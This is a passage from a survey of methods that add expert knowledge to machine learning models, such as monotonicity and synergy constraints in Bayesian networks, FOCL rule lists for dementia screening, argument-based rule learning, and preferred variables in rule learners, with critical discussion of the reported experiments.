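In Clark and Matwin's method, a rule either matches the model or does not. Real causes often change only the probability of an outcome, so researchers also looked for a way to apply the model's arrows to probabilities, mostly using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Each row resembles a rule, such as "if the patient is old and has many affected lymph nodes, the probability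 of survival is 0.4".

Wittig and Jameson (2000), in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks*, had noticed that a learned network may fit the data fairly well and still lack relationships that its designers expected. They added a term to the network's score that measures how far it violates the expert's statements. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, cited Clark and Matwin's work as a precedent and gave the statement "X raises Y" an exact meaning. For any two values x′ > x, any value y, and any fixed setting c of the other parents,

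P(Y ≤ y | x′, c) ≤ P(Y ≤ y | x, c).

This constraint means that a higher X never makes low values of Y more likely. Suppose Y is the severity of diabetes (none, mild or severe) and X is body mass index. If the probability of no diabetes is 0.8 at a low index, 0.7 at a medium one and 0.5 at a high one, it satisfies the constraint because it never increases with the index. The probability of "none or mild" must not increase either. When each variable has three values, one arrow produces four such inequalities between neighbouring rows, and the same four apply for every setting of Y's other parents.

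The program looks for the probabilities that fit the data best while satisfying the inequalities. For each inequality violated, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the violation from the measure of fit. If the result still violates an inequality, the program increases the penalty and tries again.

When the data contradict the expert, the best permitted solution is usually to make the two probabilities equal. In the invented hospital from the asthma example, 5 of 100 asthma patients and 99 of the other 900 died. If an expert states that asthma raises the risk, the program estimates the overall death rate, 10.4%, for both groups. The model then no longer predicts a lower risk for asthma patients, but it doesn't predict a higher one either.

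Altendorf and colleagues saw that this might not be what an expert wanted, so they added an optional margin, a minimum difference between the probabilities. With a margin of 0.1, the estimates in the hypothetical hospital become about 20% with asthma and 10% without. This would keep more asthma patients in hospital, but the size of the difference comes from the margin someone chose, not from the records. Altendorf and colleagues thought the proper solution would be to treat the expert's statement as a belief that data can revise, but they used a fixed margin because it was easier to compute.

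### Results with 50 examples or fewer

The researchers built five networks for public data sets, using common knowledge and earlier publications without looking at the data. The tasks were to predict:

- whether a car travels more than 28 miles per gallon;
- whether a person has diabetes;
- whether a breast tumour is malignant;
- whether a patient survives after breast cancer surgery;
- whether a buyer would find a car acceptable.

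In the first network, for example, more cylinders mean more weight, and more weight means fewer miles per gallon.

For each task, they trained the models on between 1 and 50 examples, with 50 random samples at each size, and tested them on a third of the data. They measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions. They compared the models with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every variable as a separate sign of the class. They also compared them with the expert's network without the directions, to separate the value of knowing which variables influence which from the value of knowing the direction.

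On four of the five tasks, the networks built from domain knowledge generally did better than naive Bayes when there were few examples. Adding signs to the arrows, without a margin, gave comparable or better accuracy at nearly all sample sizes. Altendorf and colleagues concluded that the constraints improve accuracy, particularly with fewer than 10 examples. But the networks with and without signs frequently tied on the smallest samples, so much of the lead over naive Bayes there came from the choice of arrows rather than their signs.

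The directions helped more on the fuel data when the researchers divided each numerical variable into three or five ranges instead of two. Using more ranges leaves fewer examples for each row of a table, so chance affects the estimates more and is more likely to put them in the wrong order. With a margin, accuracy improved more slowly as examples were added, and the models with larger margins became less accurate than the model without one. Presumably the margin kept forcing a difference of a certain size even after there were enough data to estimate the difference.

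The network for survival after surgery did worse than both naive Bayes and always predicting the most common outcome, with up to 50 examples. Altendorf and colleagues had assumed that survival becomes less likely with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and more likely in later years. In the data, both young and old patients had high survival rates, and none of the three variables had a clear association with survival on its own. The assumptions sound reasonable, and an expert could not have told from them alone that they did not suit these 306 patients.

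The researchers had started with ten data sets but dropped five because some variables had 8 to 11 parents. With ten parents of three values each, a single table has 59,049 rows, too many to estimate from 50 examples. They could have removed arrows, but this would have contradicted their understanding of the causes. A follow-up by Restificar and Dietterich, *Exploiting monotonicity via logistic regression in Bayesian network learning*, replaces the table with a logistic function and applies the constraints to its weights. In its simplest form, the function needs only one weight per parent and a constant, but it assumes the causes combine in a simple way.

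Accuracy results for decision trees were less encouraging. Altendorf and colleagues mention that standard tree programs tend to produce trees that violate monotonicity even when the training data satisfy it. Some researchers who imposed monotonicity found that the resulting trees classified less accurately but were simpler and easier to understand. People who have to justify decisions about loans or school admissions may accept that tradeoff.

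### Testing the effect of correct signs

At the same conference, Feelders and van der Gaag (2005), in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences*, presented another way to apply the constraints when every variable has two values. Their program estimates each probability from the data, then averages the estimates that are in the wrong order, giving more weight to those based on more cases. It leaves estimates that break no constraint unchanged. If an outcome occurs in 10 of 20 cases without a cause and in 2 of 5 cases with it, but the expert says the cause makes it more likely, both estimates become 12/25, or 0.48.

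An expert can also limit a sign to certain circumstances, for example by stating that a symptom matters only in patients without a particular disease. Feelders and van der Gaag noted that experts tend to find such statements easier to give than numerical probabilities, and that they are more reliable.

They tested the method on artificial samples from two medical networks, so they knew the true probabilities and could be sure the signs were correct. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learned probabilities match the true ones and grows as they differ. On a small network about brain tumours, the signs reduced the average divergence from 0.215 to 0.189 with 20 cases, a fall of 12%. Adding the statements about circumstances reduced it further, to 0.181. With 1,500 cases, the signs alone reduced it only from 0.0043 to 0.0041.

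The second network, for determining the stage of oesophageal cancer, had 40 variables and was built with specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The signs reduced the divergence by about 4% with 50 cases and 3% with 1,500. Even correct causal knowledge had a small effect, because the probabilities estimated from the data were usually in the right order anyway. These figures measure how well the network describes the data as a whole, and a lower divergence may not lead to more correct diagnoses.

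Feelders and van der Gaag argued that doctors would be more likely to accept a network that agrees with their knowledge, but they did not ask any doctors. *A New Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (Feelders, 2007) notes that Wittig and Jameson had made the same argument. The argument was plausible, but none of the numerical results test it.

### Causes that reinforce each other

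*Knowledge Intensive Learning* (Yang and Natarajan, 2013) extended the method of Altendorf and colleagues to synergy, in which each of two causes has a larger effect when the other is present. A single arrow cannot show how two causes act together. Suppose the risk of a heart attack is 5% for people with neither high cholesterol nor high blood pressure, 12% with high cholesterol alone, and 10% with high blood pressure alone. High blood pressure adds 5 points on its own, so if the two are synergistic, it must add at least 5 points to the 12% risk with high cholesterol, making the risk with both at least 17%.

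The opposite relation is sub-synergy. The risk of heart disease is higher in men and rises with age, but it rises more steeply in women. Being male therefore adds less to the risk at older ages.

Yang and Natarajan also dealt with the problem of too many parents. They divided the causes into small sets, learned a table for each set, and combined the results with a formula called Noisy-Or:

P(Y = 1) = 1 − ∏ (1 − qᵢpᵢ).

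Here pᵢ is the probability that set i is active, and qᵢ is the probability that an active set produces the outcome. With seven two-valued causes, a full table needs 128 probabilities. If the expert divides the causes into three pairs and one single cause, 14 probabilities and four values of q are enough.

The formula assumes that the sets act independently. If one set alone would produce the outcome with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.3, together they produce it with probability 0.44, which is less than the sum. Causes that the expert puts in different sets therefore cannot reinforce each other in the model, even if they do in reality.

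Yang and Natarajan tested six combinations of these ideas on 11 public data sets of 100 to 300 cases, on subjects including heart disease, credit approval and types of glass, and measured accuracy by AUC. Models with monotonicity or synergy constraints did better than a table learned from the data alone. They also did significantly better than Noisy-Or without constraints on nine of the 11 data sets. Adding Noisy-Or to the constraints improved the results on seven data sets and made no significant difference on the others.

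Synergy statements added little to simple directions. The two performed about equally well in most domains, but synergy alone did significantly worse on breast cancer recurrence. For that task, Yang and Natarajan had specified a synergy between age and menopause and a sub-synergy between tumour size and malignancy. More detailed causal knowledge gives an expert more opportunities to be wrong, and a synergy constrains four probabilities while a direction constrains two.

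In the same network, radiation treatment makes recurrence less likely. But doctors may give radiation more often to patients whose cancer they expect to return. The records could then show radiation associated with more recurrence, a reversal like the one for asthma, and a model that includes the treatment's true effect could score worse on them.

The improvement over data alone is also partly due to a weak baseline. A full table for five causes has 32 rows, many of which will contain only a few of the 144 to 300 cases, so almost any reasonable restriction would help. Yang and Natarajan did not include naive Bayes, which had done well on some of the earlier tasks. Each of their test sets also contained only about 10 to 30 cases. Their experiments are better evidence that directions help a model with too many probabilities to estimate than that they help the best model available.

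Researchers still use statements about monotonicity and synergy. *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) expresses both as constraints on probabilistic circuits, a more recent family of models, and uses the risk of diabetes in pregnancy as its main example. It also lets an expert require caution about false negatives, which is a judgement about how serious those errors are rather than a claim about causes.

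## Rules that medical experts will accept, 1997–2001

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), a team at the University of California, Irvine, changed the rule learner FOCL so that it could use a variable only in the direction an expert had declared. They then asked two neurologists how willing they would be to follow its rules. Eight years later, Feelders and van der Gaag argued that doctors would prefer models that agree with medical knowledge.

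### A rule list for dementia screening

The team wanted a simple way to detect early dementia. Most patients do not see a doctor about memory loss until four years after it begins, and general practitioners often miss the early signs in people who come for other reasons. The data came from a research consortium's registry for Alzheimer's disease and included each person's age, sex, years of education and answers to two short memory tests, along with whether the person was normal or mildly impaired.

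In one task, the patient repeats a name and address and has to recall them several minutes later. The examiner records how many repetitions the patient needed and how many mistakes they made recalling the address. Doctors normally add up the scores on all the questions and compare the total with a threshold. The team suspected that some questions matter more than others. In earlier work, every learning method they tried was more accurate than the threshold, and none was much better than the rest. This made rules attractive, since practitioners can follow them easily.

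FOCL had no domain theory for this task, so it learned from the data alone, as FOIL does. From 300 patient records it produced this rule list:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address and is over 86, predict normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
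4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

Four of the seven conditions go in the wrong direction, treating not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing extra repetitions and being very old as signs of being normal. The first rule predicts normal for a 75-year-old with 8 years of education who knows neither the date nor the street. If the same patient gives the correct date, none of the first three rules fits and the prediction changes to impaired. CN2 and C4.5, a widely used program that learns trees and rules, had similar problems on these data.

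### Declaring a direction for each variable

In the new version of FOCL, the expert first declares how each variable relates to each class, and FOCL then ignores any condition that contradicts this. For example, rules for normal patients can only test whether the number of recall mistakes is below some value, while rules for impaired patients can only test whether it is above some value. For yes-or-no variables, the expert specifies which answer may count towards each class. Variables without a declared direction remain unrestricted.

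This took little work for the memory tests, because a higher number in the data always meant a worse answer. The team also declared that impairment becomes more likely with age and less likely with education.

FOCL checks one condition at a time, but with two classes this is enough to make the whole list monotonic. Suppose the list predicts normal for a patient, and the patient then makes fewer mistakes. The patient still satisfies any rule for normal that they satisfied before. They cannot newly satisfy a rule for impaired, because those rules can only require more mistakes, not fewer. The prediction therefore stays normal.

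One list that FOCL learned with the constraints was:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 11 years of education and made fewer than 2 errors saying the months backwards, predict normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 17 years of education, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

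This list never treats a wrong answer as a good sign, but it classifies everyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they get every question wrong. A neurologist would have good reason to reject it, even though it is consistent with the declared directions.

### The effect on accuracy

To measure accuracy, Pazzani and colleagues randomly split the data into 210 training patients and 105 test patients, and repeated this 50 times. FOCL classified 90.7% of the test patients correctly with the constraints and 90.6% without them, which is not a significant difference. Without constraints, the average list had 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 violated the declared directions, so only 54% of the conditions were consistent with them. With constraints, the average list had 4.30 conditions and no violations.

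The team also reversed every constraint, telling FOCL, for example, that dementia becomes less likely with age. Accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%, so the original directions contained useful information. But the drop was surprisingly small, and FOCL with reversed constraints still did better than C4.5's trees (86.7%) and rules (82.6%).

A list learned under the reversed constraints can only switch from impaired to normal as a patient's answers get worse. Such a list probably could not be right 88% of the time unless one class was much more common than the other, so that the default rule was usually correct. Pazzani and colleagues do not report how common each class was. If this explanation is right, overall accuracy was a crude measure here, as it was for pneumonia, because two lists with the same accuracy could miss quite different numbers of impaired patients.

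The way FOCL assembled its lists affected accuracy much more than the constraints did. When it put all its rules in order of estimated accuracy, 86.0% of its predictions were correct. When it instead built the list one step at a time, adding a rule or just its first conditions only if this improved accuracy, 90.6% were correct.

### Why the violations arise

Pazzani and colleagues gave two reasons why a program might choose a condition that contradicts correct expert knowledge. One is chance. A doctor may have misdiagnosed a patient, an examiner may have written down the wrong answer, or a patient may have guessed the day of the week correctly. Such accidents matter most near the end of a rule, because the program judges each new condition only on the patients who satisfy the earlier ones.

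Suppose 60% of impaired patients and 20% of normal patients do not know the date. If only three patients of each kind remain, there is about a 6% chance that more normal patients than impaired ones will not know it. With 20 such questions, on average at least one will show this reversal. With 30 patients of each kind, the chance of a reversal on a single question is below one in a thousand.

Shortening the rules removes many of these late conditions. The lists ordered by estimated accuracy averaged 18.63 conditions and 12.13 violations, far more than the lists that FOCL built step by step. But almost half of the conditions in the shorter lists still contradicted expert knowledge, so shortening the rules only partly solves the problem.

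The other reason is that the program often has to choose among several conditions that are about equally informative. If the one with the highest score contradicts the expert, another may be nearly as good. This is a case of underspecification. Pazzani and colleagues cite Murphy and Pazzani (1994), who used a massively parallel computer to find every decision tree that fitted a set of 20 training examples. There were more than 25,000. Many were very complex, but on average 20 of them had five tests or fewer, so a preference for small trees would not have settled the choice. When so many models fit the data, an expert can rule out the unacceptable ones without losing accuracy.

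Neither reason explains the asthma rule, which reflected a real association.

Constraints on direction can also improve accuracy. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) found that such constraints significantly improved performance on a credit card task and a medical diagnosis task. The dementia result therefore does not rule out this benefit. Researchers returned to the question in the 2020s, including in a study of prostate cancer.

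### Letting strong evidence override a constraint

The 1997 version of FOCL could not use a forbidden condition, however strongly the data supported it. Pazzani and colleagues planned to let the program violate a constraint when no permitted condition was informative enough. Others had already treated monotonicity as one goal among several. *Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms*, for example, proposed building decision trees by considering both errors and monotonicity when choosing each test, for uses such as credit scoring and insurance premiums.

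*Learning with Globally Predictive Tests* (Pazzani, 1998) took the directions from the data instead of from an expert. The program could use a condition in a rule only if that condition, taken alone, also predicted the rule's class. Pazzani mainly wanted to make rules easier to understand, but the restriction also improved accuracy on a number of problems. A softer version let a rule break the restriction if the rule was better than the alternatives by a statistically significant margin.

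This method works well against chance patterns among the few patients left at the end of a rule, but it doesn't protect against misleading associations in the data as a whole. Asthma on its own predicted survival in the pneumonia records, so the program would have allowed it as a sign of low risk. Only someone who knew about asthma from another source could have specified that it raises risk.

### What the neurologists thought

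For the survey, the team drew 16 random subsets of 200 patients and ran FOCL on each one with and without constraints. They printed the 32 rule lists on separate sheets and showed them to each neurologist in random order. The neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Average rating without constraints | Average rating with constraints |
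|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences, of 2.31 and 2.13 points, were statistically significant. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and did not know its aims, so the second neurologist's ratings are more convincing evidence of a preference. They are also less encouraging, because even with the constraints the average was only 2.38 out of 10, and this neurologist seems unlikely to use many of the lists.

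The significance tests compared lists learned from the same subsets of patients. The results suggest that these two neurologists would also prefer the constrained version in other pairs of lists, but two raters are too few to tell how many other doctors would agree.

The ratings depended more on the number of violations in a list than on its length. The correlation between violations and ratings had a magnitude of 0.43 for the first neurologist and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for the number of conditions. This finding was useful because researchers had usually tried to make rules comprehensible by shortening them. But even for the second neurologist, violations account for only about 39% of the variation in the ratings (0.62 squared).

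The team's other 1997 paper, *Beyond Concise and Colorful*, also concluded that rules are more intelligible when they are consistent with existing knowledge. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle extended the work to a second medical problem in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). They ran a rule learner with and without monotonicity constraints on data for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability, then again asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. The rules learned with constraints were at least as accurate, and on average the experts were more willing to use them.

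The same approach worked for linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted variables. Ordinary regression can give a variable a weight with the wrong sign, so a factor that should raise a borrower's credit score lowers it. Pazzani's *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge* describes a constrained form of regression that predicted about as accurately and produced equations people were more willing to use.

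All these results concern what people said they would do, and a doctor who rates a rule 6 out of 10 may never use it in a clinic.

### Symptoms and causes

Pazzani and colleagues acknowledged that their variables were mostly effects of the condition they wanted to predict, whereas Pazzani's earlier work had concerned causes. Not knowing the date, for example, is an effect of dementia, so teaching a patient the date would improve the test score without treating the disease. Pazzani and colleagues also thought it would be difficult to express what is known about the causes of dementia as a qualitative model like those of Clark and Matwin.

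An expert who knows whether a disease makes a finding more or less likely can tell which direction a rule should take, even though the finding is an effect of the disease and not a cause. In the invented example, 60% of impaired and 20% of normal patients do not know the date. If 30% of all patients are impaired, then by Bayes' rule the probability of impairment is 56% for patients who do not know the date and 18% for those who do. Because dementia makes the error more likely, the error makes a diagnosis of dementia more likely.

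Education is more complicated, because people with little schooling tend to make more mistakes on such tests even when they are healthy. Suppose that 20% of people are impaired, whatever their education, and that 80% of impaired people do badly on the test. Among healthy people, 40% of those with little schooling do badly, but only 10% of those with a lot. The probability of impairment after a bad result is then 33% for someone with little schooling and 67% for someone with a lot, because little schooling is another possible explanation for the mistakes.

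In this example, among people with the same bad result, those with more education are more likely to be impaired, which is the opposite of the direction the team declared. The true effect depends on how strongly education protects against dementia and how strongly it affects the test, and FOCL's accuracy does not show its direction. But even if dementia is less common among educated people overall, it can be wrong to require that more education lower the predicted risk in a rule that also uses test scores.

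### Do experts just favour what they already believe?

One objection to the ratings is that experts may prefer a rule because it is familiar. Pazzani and colleagues built the constrained lists to agree with medical knowledge, so it isn't surprising that neurologists preferred them. The lists they preferred were also only about as accurate as the others.

Later research distinguishes a model's agreement with prior knowledge from its acceptance by users. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, and more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that follow from the user's prior knowledge. Justifiability, a term the paper takes from Martens and Baesens (2010), is essentially what consistency measures. The constraints may be strict or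 flexible, and a 2011 paper by Martens and colleagues also includes constraints on several variables at once, such as a preference for certain groups of variables.

They consider justifiability necessary but not sufficient for plausibility. In an earlier study of cities, people gave high ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of life for cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, though neither rule contradicts common knowledge. The second neurologist's low ratings for the constrained lists fit this pattern.

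To find out what makes rules plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues recruited 390 people online in the United States, Britain and Canada and collected nearly 3,000 judgments from them. Participants saw pairs of learned rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films or poisonous mushrooms, and said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. Each pair normally contained a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. The researchers chose topics that participants could understand but were unlikely to know well enough to judge whether a rule was correct.

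Participants did not prefer the shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they weakly preferred the longer ones. Except on films, the two rules in a pair were usually about equally reliable on the data, so a difference in accuracy can't explain this preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. Kliegr (2017), in *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-based Machine Learning Models*, also found evidence that people are insensitive to sample size, giving too little weight to how many cases support a rule. A doctor with this bias might accept a familiar rule based on five patients.

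These participants were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants would have to rely on common sense. Neurologists know a great deal about dementia, so the experiments do not show that their ratings were biased, only that people can find one rule more convincing than another for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Acceptance is therefore a poor substitute for a test on new patients.

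Experts can also be reasonable to favour what they already believe, because their beliefs may rest on far more evidence than one data set. Suppose a neurologist is 95% sure that a certain mistake is a sign of dementia, and a pattern among a few patients is three times as likely if the opposite is true. The neurologist should still be about 86% sure. If the pattern were 1,000 times as likely under the opposite view, the neurologist should be only about 2% sure. A strict constraint treats the expert as completely certain. The softer constraints that Pazzani introduced in 1998 are closer to how a careful expert would reason.

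Pazzani and colleagues addressed the worry that constraints could reject surprising discoveries. They wrote that people could tolerate violations of the constraints if these were necessary for accurate results, and that research into their causes might produce new insights. On the dementia data, the violations were unnecessary because FOCL was just as accurate without them. Anyone can make the same comparison by training a program with and without the constraints.

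If the constraints lowered accuracy, that would be a good reason to investigate the forbidden rule, but not to adopt it straight away, because forbidding the asthma rule could also lower accuracy on the old records.

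## Causal maps, arguments and preferred conditions, 2005–2023

Declaring a direction for each variable was easy for the dementia data, because everyone knows which answer on a memory test is wrong. This is harder in other fields. A mining engineer may know that a sensor matters without knowing which reading is dangerous, and a doctor may be able to explain why one patient died but not state a general rule. From 2005 onwards, researchers asked experts for other kinds of knowledge, from a map of the causes in a whole field to a rating of a few groups of patients. Their methods also differ in how they handle conflicts between the data and the expert.

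### A map of causes

*DrC4.5* (Baglioni, Furletti and Turini, 2005) adapts the decision-tree learner C4.5 to use an expert's knowledge of causal dependencies between the columns of a table. It represents this knowledge as a Bayesian causal map. A causal map is a diagram of what a person believes causes what. The Bayesian version adds probabilities, which makes it a kind of Bayesian network.

Such a map could help a tree learner apply the principle behind Cox's tests of causal graphs while it builds the tree. Suppose salt causes strokes only by raising blood pressure. If a question about salt scores well in a branch that has already divided the patients finely by blood pressure, the good score is probably due to chance.

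The paper's abstract gives no accuracy results, so it is not evidence that a causal map improves a tree. KDD Lab's *Bayesian Causal Maps* lists a 2006 follow-up in which the same researchers combined expert knowledge and data mining in a tool for analysing economic plans.

### Explaining one case at a time

Drawing a causal map takes general knowledge of a field, which experts often find hard to put into words. Možina (2009), in *Argument Based Machine Learning*, reports that experts find it much easier to explain single cases. A forecaster without a complete theory of rain can still say that it rained on a particular day because the air pressure was low the day before. The explanation does not have to hold for all other days.

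Možina, Žabkar and Bratko had introduced a way to use such explanations in 2007. Their program, ABCN2, extends CN2 with arguments, each giving one or more reasons why a particular example belongs to its class. A CN2 rule covers any example that meets all its conditions, but an ABCN2 rule can cover an argued example only if its conditions also include all the reasons in at least one of the expert's arguments for that class. The expert can also argue against a class, and a rule that contains the reasons in such an argument cannot cover the example.

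Suppose the humidity was 90% on the rainy day, and the forecaster attributed the rain to low pressure. A rule must then include low pressure to cover that day, so "if pressure is low and humidity is above 80%, predict rain" covers it, but "if humidity is above 80%, predict rain" does not, however accurate it is. The program still uses the data to determine whether to add humidity or any other condition to the expert's reason. It treats examples without arguments as CN2 does.

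No expert would explain thousands of examples, so the program chooses which ones the expert explains. It learns rules, looks for a "critical example" that they fail to predict well, and shows it to the expert. It then adds the expert's argument and learns again, repeating the process until it finds no more critical examples. *Automated Feedback Generation* describes the same loop in a teaching program, where an expert first explains examples to establish the concepts and students later explain examples to learn them. In *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* (2018), Možina argued for working in turns because experts cannot supply all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first.

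This loop would probably have missed the asthma rule. The doctor explains examples that the current rules get wrong, and "if asthma, predict survival" is right about almost every asthma patient in the records. In the invented hospital, the doctor might be asked about one of the five asthma patients who died. If the doctor answered "because of asthma", the program would have to find a rule that predicts death and includes asthma. That rule would fit only a few patients, and the 95 survivors would still count as evidence that asthma is safe.

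Arguments also bias how a program compares rules. The more candidate rules it tests, the more chance is likely to inflate the best one's score. A rule that must contain three of the expert's reasons is chosen from far fewer candidates than an unrestricted rule, so its estimated accuracy is less inflated, and the program would wrongly rank the unrestricted rule higher.

Možina's correction lowers a rule's estimated accuracy according to how many candidate rules the program examined. It made ordinary CN2, which doesn't use arguments, significantly more accurate. A fair test of arguments therefore has to use the correction in both CN2 and the program that uses arguments, or part of the gain may come from the correction.

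Možina compared ABCN2 with CN2 and other methods on several problems, including the approval of welfare benefits, infections in elderly patients, heart disease and credit decisions. ABCN2 produced more accurate and more comprehensible rules than CN2 in every experiment. But each one took an expert's time, so there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test.

Možina therefore also gave ABCN2 random arguments. These did not make its rules less accurate, and Možina concluded that an expert's arguments could do no harm as long as they were better than random. This does not quite follow, because a mistaken expert may give the same wrong reason for one example after another, and that reason may match a misleading pattern in the data. Random errors vary, and few of them will match a pattern in the data.

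### Rules and conditions chosen by the user

An ABCN2 argument applies to one example. Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś (2018), in *GuideR*, let the user dictate parts of the final model. Their program, like CN2, learns a rule, sets aside the cases it covers, and repeats. It builds each rule by adding the best conditions one at a time, then prunes it by removing conditions as long as this does not reduce the rule's quality. The user can supply:

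- initial rules, which have to appear in the model;
- preferred conditions, such as "the coal cutter is running", or preferred variables, for which the program finds the best threshold;
- forbidden conditions or variables.

The program processes the initial rules first and, if the user allows it, adds conditions to them. When it builds a new rule, it tries preferred conditions first, up to a maximum set by the user, then preferred variables, and then everything else. The user can also set how many rules may use each preferred item. Pruning cannot remove anything the user supplied. Forbidden items are excluded only when the program chooses conditions by itself, so if a user both prefers and forbids a variable, the preference takes precedence.

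The first test was to predict whether a coal mine would have a strong tremor in the next eight-hour shift. This happened in only 170 of 2,584 cases, so a program could be right 93% of the time by never predicting a tremor. Sikora and colleagues therefore measured accuracy by the geometric mean of the share of dangerous shifts and the share of safe shifts that the rules classified correctly.

| What the user required | Geometric mean |
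|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.708 |
| Use of the pulse count from the most active vibration sensor | 0.711 |
| Only two rules, both based on that pulse count | 0.627 |
| One of the mine's own hazard ratings in every rule | 0.580 |

Requiring the pulse count made no significant difference to accuracy and reduced the number of rules from 67 to 39. The other two requirements made the rules significantly less accurate. This was true of the hazard ratings even though they came from methods that mining experts had developed and the user's conditions for them were sensible. Rules for danger could not use the lowest rating, and rules for safety could use only the two lowest. These rules recognised only 42% of the dangerous shifts, compared with 67% for the automatic rules.

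Sikora and colleagues also forbade groups of variables to find out which instruments mattered for the forecasts. When they excluded data from the seismometers, the geometric mean fell to 0.622. When they instead excluded most of the variables from geophones, the other type of sensor, it was 0.701, about as good as with no restrictions. These results suggest that the seismometers matter more. Sikora and colleagues concluded that forecasters cannot do without geophones, but the version that scored 0.622 had kept the geophone data.

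Causal knowledge helped with the second problem, forecasting the methane level in a coal mine over the next three minutes. The mine releases more methane while the cutting machine is running, but the machine appeared only twice in the automatic rules. Sikora and colleagues measured error on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1 and lower is better. The automatic rules scored 0.918. The error fell to 0.811 when three rules had to include the condition that the machine was running and three the condition that it was not. It fell to 0.793 when five rules had to combine a running machine with a current methane level below 1%.

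But when every rule had to use the state of the machine and two other chosen variables, the error rose to 1.174, which is worse than predicting the average. A correct belief about a cause can make the rules less accurate if the user applies it too widely. The size of the gains is uncertain, because the researchers tried every version on the same test data and did not test the differences for significance.

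The third data set described 187 children who had received bone marrow transplants. Doctors wanted to examine whether a larger dose of a certain type of cell prolongs survival. Four sets of rules built around this idea predicted survival slightly less accurately than the automatic rules, but none of the differences was significant. Doctors could thus get the rules they were interested in with little apparent loss of accuracy, although with so few patients the test could easily have missed a real loss.

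### Trying preferred variables first

In *Discovering Rule Lists with Preferred Variables*, Papagianni and van Leeuwen (2023) asked less of the expert, who only has to name a few variables he or she expects to be useful. They also wanted the data to be able to override these preferences. Their program, S-Classy, learns rule lists in which each rule gives a probability for every class.

S-Classy judges a list by how much it compresses the data. Imagine sending someone the class of every case when they already have all the other columns. You could send the classes directly, or you could send a rule list followed by the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the second message in bits is

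L(R) + L(Y | X, R),

where L(R) is the length of the rule list R, and L(Y | X, R) is the length of the classes Y for someone who has the list and the other columns X. A rule is worth adding only if it saves more bits than it takes to write down, which guards against rules that fit by chance.

The program works as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains only the default rule.
2. For each preferred variable, search for rules that include a condition on it.
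3. If these searches produce no candidates, or no preferred variables are left, search all the variables.
4. Choose the candidate that saves the most bits per case it covers. For example, a rule that saves 60 bits on 30 cases beats one that saves 80 bits on 80 cases.
5. If this rule shortens the total message, add it to the list, remove its variables from the preferred set and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

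Papagianni and van Leeuwen tested S-Classy on 14 public data sets. They had no experts, so they trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on each data set and used the tenth of the variables most important to the forest as the preferences. They measured compression as the share of bits saved compared with using the default rule alone. It ranged from 0.10 on a diabetes data set to 0.97 on one about mushrooms. With preferences, compression was the same to two decimal places on 12 data sets and lower on the other two, falling from 0.13 to 0.12 for heart disease and from 0.64 to 0.62 for wine. With preferences, AUC rose by 0.01 on three data sets and did not change on the rest.

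This experiment does not measure the value of human knowledge, because the preferences came from a random forest trained on the same data as the rules, including the cases later used for testing. The forest could only select variables that were already good predictors in those data, so one trained on the pneumonia records might well have selected asthma. On 10 of the data sets, the program without preferences always used one of the variables the forest selected in its first rule anyway.

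When Papagianni and van Leeuwen gave the program the least important variables as preferences, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on five data sets. One was the mushroom data, where the program had an AUC of 1.00 without preferences. They had intended the program to fall back on other variables if the expert was wrong, and they acknowledged that poorly chosen preferences carry a risk.

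Step 3 appears to be the cause. The program searches the other variables only if the preferred ones produce no candidates. If the preferred variables produce only useless candidates, the best of these does not shorten the message, so the program stops without searching the other variables. A full search before stopping would presumably solve this.

### Asking clinicians to rate groups of patients

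Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, first had a program learn rules, then asked experts to judge them. They used RuleFit, a method that builds many small decision trees, turns their paths into rules and adds up the weights of the rules that fit a case. It penalises large weights, so most rules get a weight of zero. RuleFit kept 126 of about 2,000 rules for predicting death in hospital, based on the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital.

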